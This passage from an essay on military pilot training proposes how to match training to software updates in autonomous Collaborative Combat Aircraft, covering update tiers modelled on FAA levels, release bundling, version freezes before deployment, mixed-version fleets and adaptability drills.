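The amount of training can then depend on what has changed for the crew. The following scheme is based on the FAA's levels, but it is not established practice, and its examples and times are invented.

| Update | Example | Who needs to know | Proportionate training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible change in behaviour | The software runs faster but flies the same paths | Maintainers and instructors | None for pilots. Engineers record the new version number |
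| Better performance within the same limits | The camera identifies 98% of aircraft correctly in clear air, up from 95%, and still errs in haze | Pilots who direct CCAs | A half-page notice, repeated in the next briefing |
| Moved error boundary | The camera now errs in low sun instead of haze | Pilots who direct CCAs or act on their reports | A 20-minute briefing and an hour in a simulator before the next flight |
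| Changed working agreement | After losing its datalink, the CCA flies home at once instead of circling | Everyone who shares the airspace | A briefing for everyone, and a simulator drill for pilots who direct CCAs |

If pilots get a notice about every update and 40 out of 50 require nothing of them, they will probably skim the ten that matter. But the vendor shouldn't decide alone that a change is invisible to pilots, because it may have a commercial reason to play the change down, as Boeing did. A test squadron could decide instead, after comparing the old and new versions.

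If a software change improves a camera only in clear air, a notice is enough, because a pilot who forgets it will just keep checking some identifications she could have accepted. The greater risk is that she reads "improved camera" and stops checking in haze too. Engineers should therefore write down what has not improved, and the briefing officer should ask someone in the room to repeat it.

When the error boundary moves from haze to low sun, pilots need practice because they have to break one habit and form another. A simulator makes this much quicker. Suppose the new version misidentifies 30% of aircraft in low sun. A pilot who practises ten identifications in low sun has a 97% chance of seeing at least one error (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If only one in ten identifications on ordinary missions happens in low sun, she would need about 100 identifications in flight to get the same experience. The instructor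 should also include some hazy scenes, so that she learns to stop making unnecessary checks. She may know the new rule and still forget it when she is busy, so she should also be flying her own aircraft throughout, which means something like Level D.

The correction to the early turn should be classified as a moved error boundary, although its engineers would probably call it a performance improvement. Pilots had built a tactic around the turn at 35 miles, and the correction makes that tactic wrong. Someone who knows how crews use the aircraft has to help classify each update, because engineers can't learn this from the code.

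A new rule for what a CCA does when it loses its datalink may take one line of code, but it affects more people than any of the other examples. In a strike package of 150 aircraft, pilots who have never directed a CCA may have planned to stay clear of the point where it would circle under the old rule. They need to know that it will now cross their path on its way home. A briefing and a few questions, roughly Level B, would be enough for them. The pilots who direct CCAs should rehearse the new drill until they stop looking for the aircraft at the old point, and repeat it at intervals, as 737 pilots do with their emergency procedures. Engineers should load such updates into every CCA on an agreed date, because having the old and new rules in the same airspace would be more dangerous than having either one alone.

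### Small releases or bundles

Jensen hopes to load a fix by the next morning, which would leave almost no time for this training. An overnight fix could still work well in his own unit, because the crew that reported the fault already knows what the engineers are going to change, but a pilot in another squadron who wasn't at the debrief won't know what is different.

Bundling changes into fewer releases saves training time. Suppose engineers make 12 changes a year that pilots have to practise, and each training session takes an hour for travel and preparation, plus 20 minutes for each change. Monthly releases would take each pilot 16 hours a year, and quarterly releases with three changes each would take eight. For 500 pilots, that saves 4,000 hours a year. But crews would wait an average of six weeks for a finished correction with quarterly releases, compared with two weeks with monthly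 ones, and would fly with the fault in the meantime.

Bundled updates can also make a CCA harder to learn. If three things have changed at once and the aircraft does something odd, the pilot has more possible explanations to consider. The changes may interact, so instructors would have to test them together as well as separately.

The best arrangement is probably to schedule updates according to whether crews need to practise with them. Engineers could release invisible changes and improvements within the same limits as soon as they have tested them, because crews don't have to remember anything new. They would hold changes that require practice for a quarterly release, unless they correct a dangerous fault. In that case, the commander can forbid the affected use immediately, and crews can practise with the correction before the commander lifts the restriction.

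### Freezing a version before a deployment

A squadron going to war could stop accepting software updates, say, 30 days before it leaves. Its pilots would then train and fight with the same version, and would not have to learn where a new version makes errors while they are deploying.

But combat is also when updates may be most valuable. Penney raised the example of war reserve modes, settings that a military keeps secret in peacetime so that its enemy can't prepare for them. An enemy radar might switch to such a mode on the first night and make every CCA misjudge its distance. A complete freeze would also prevent the frequent improvements that Helfrich wants.

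A freeze with exceptions is more sensible. The commander would accept an update only if the fault it corrects is likely to do more harm than the pilots' unfamiliarity with the new version. The squadron could take a simulator along, so that crews get at least an hour with the new software before they depend on it. It should also keep the old version, although pilots who have begun to learn the new one would need a briefing before switching back.

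Freezing one squadron's software also means that formations may mix versions, because other squadrons will go on updating. If 90% of the CCAs in a region have the new version and a formation draws four of them at random, the chance that at least one has an older version is about 34% (1 − 0.9⁴). The fleet is likely to be mixed even without freezes, because Helfrich wants to keep more than one vendor for as long as possible, potentially even into large-scale production.

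The FAA recommends that pilots who fly several generations of the 737 alternate the aircraft in which they take their regular checks. The FAA lets airlines test pilots' knowledge of some other differences between the aircraft more simply, for example with a questionnaire, unless pilots gradually lose that knowledge. A CCA pilot might similarly alternate between two vendors' software in the simulator.

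The Air Force would also need to reconsider pilot currency, which the FAA's guidance defines as the experience a person needs within a set period to operate an aircraft safely. A CCA pilot could have flown yesterday and still have no experience with the software version loaded overnight. Her training record should therefore list software versions as well as dates, and a scheduler should check it against the software on the aircraft she is due to direct. The FAA did something similar when it required training to fly with version P12.1.2 or later.

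### Aircraft that report their own changes

A scheduler can't foresee every handover in flight, so when a pilot takes control of a CCA, its software could check which version she last trained on and show her the differences that matter. For the early turn, her tablet might display "turns at 25 miles, was 35".

This would help most when she unexpectedly takes over another squadron's aircraft. It would also solve the problem of missing ten small updates, because the software can compare the two versions rather than show her ten notices. Before a planned mission, the same list could appear in the briefing, where she has time to ask questions. In the air, the tablet would then need to warn her only if the version differed from the one in the briefing.

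But a CCA can report only the changes that engineers have found and listed. If retraining has moved an error boundary without anyone noticing, the tablet will show nothing, and she may assume that nothing has changed. A message in the middle of a fight also comes too late for her to practise. The display should therefore show her when a change requires training she hasn't had, so that she can refuse control or use the aircraft only for simpler tasks.

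### Practising for changes nobody has announced

Of these remedies, only training in general adaptability could help with a change nobody knows about. Perturbation training, which disrupts a team's routine during practice, could include changes to the CCA. For example, in one simulator session out of ten, the instructor might load a different version of its software without warning. The debrief would establish how long the pilot took to notice, what she did in the meantime and whether she warned anyone else.

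The method is largely untested with machine partners. A pilot may learn to adapt to the software versions her instructor uses but still miss a different kind of change. She may also become so suspicious that she checks everything, which would waste much of the CCA's value. Instructors can look for this by scoring her unnecessary checks in the nine sessions where nothing has changed.

General adaptability training can't replace specific instruction when engineers know what they have changed. A very adaptable pilot might need three attacks to work out that the CCA now turns at 25 miles, but a briefing officer could tell her in ten seconds. Her adaptability training should teach her to spot trouble and fall back on something safe, such as moving the CCA away from the other aircraft and doing its job herself until she knows what has changed.
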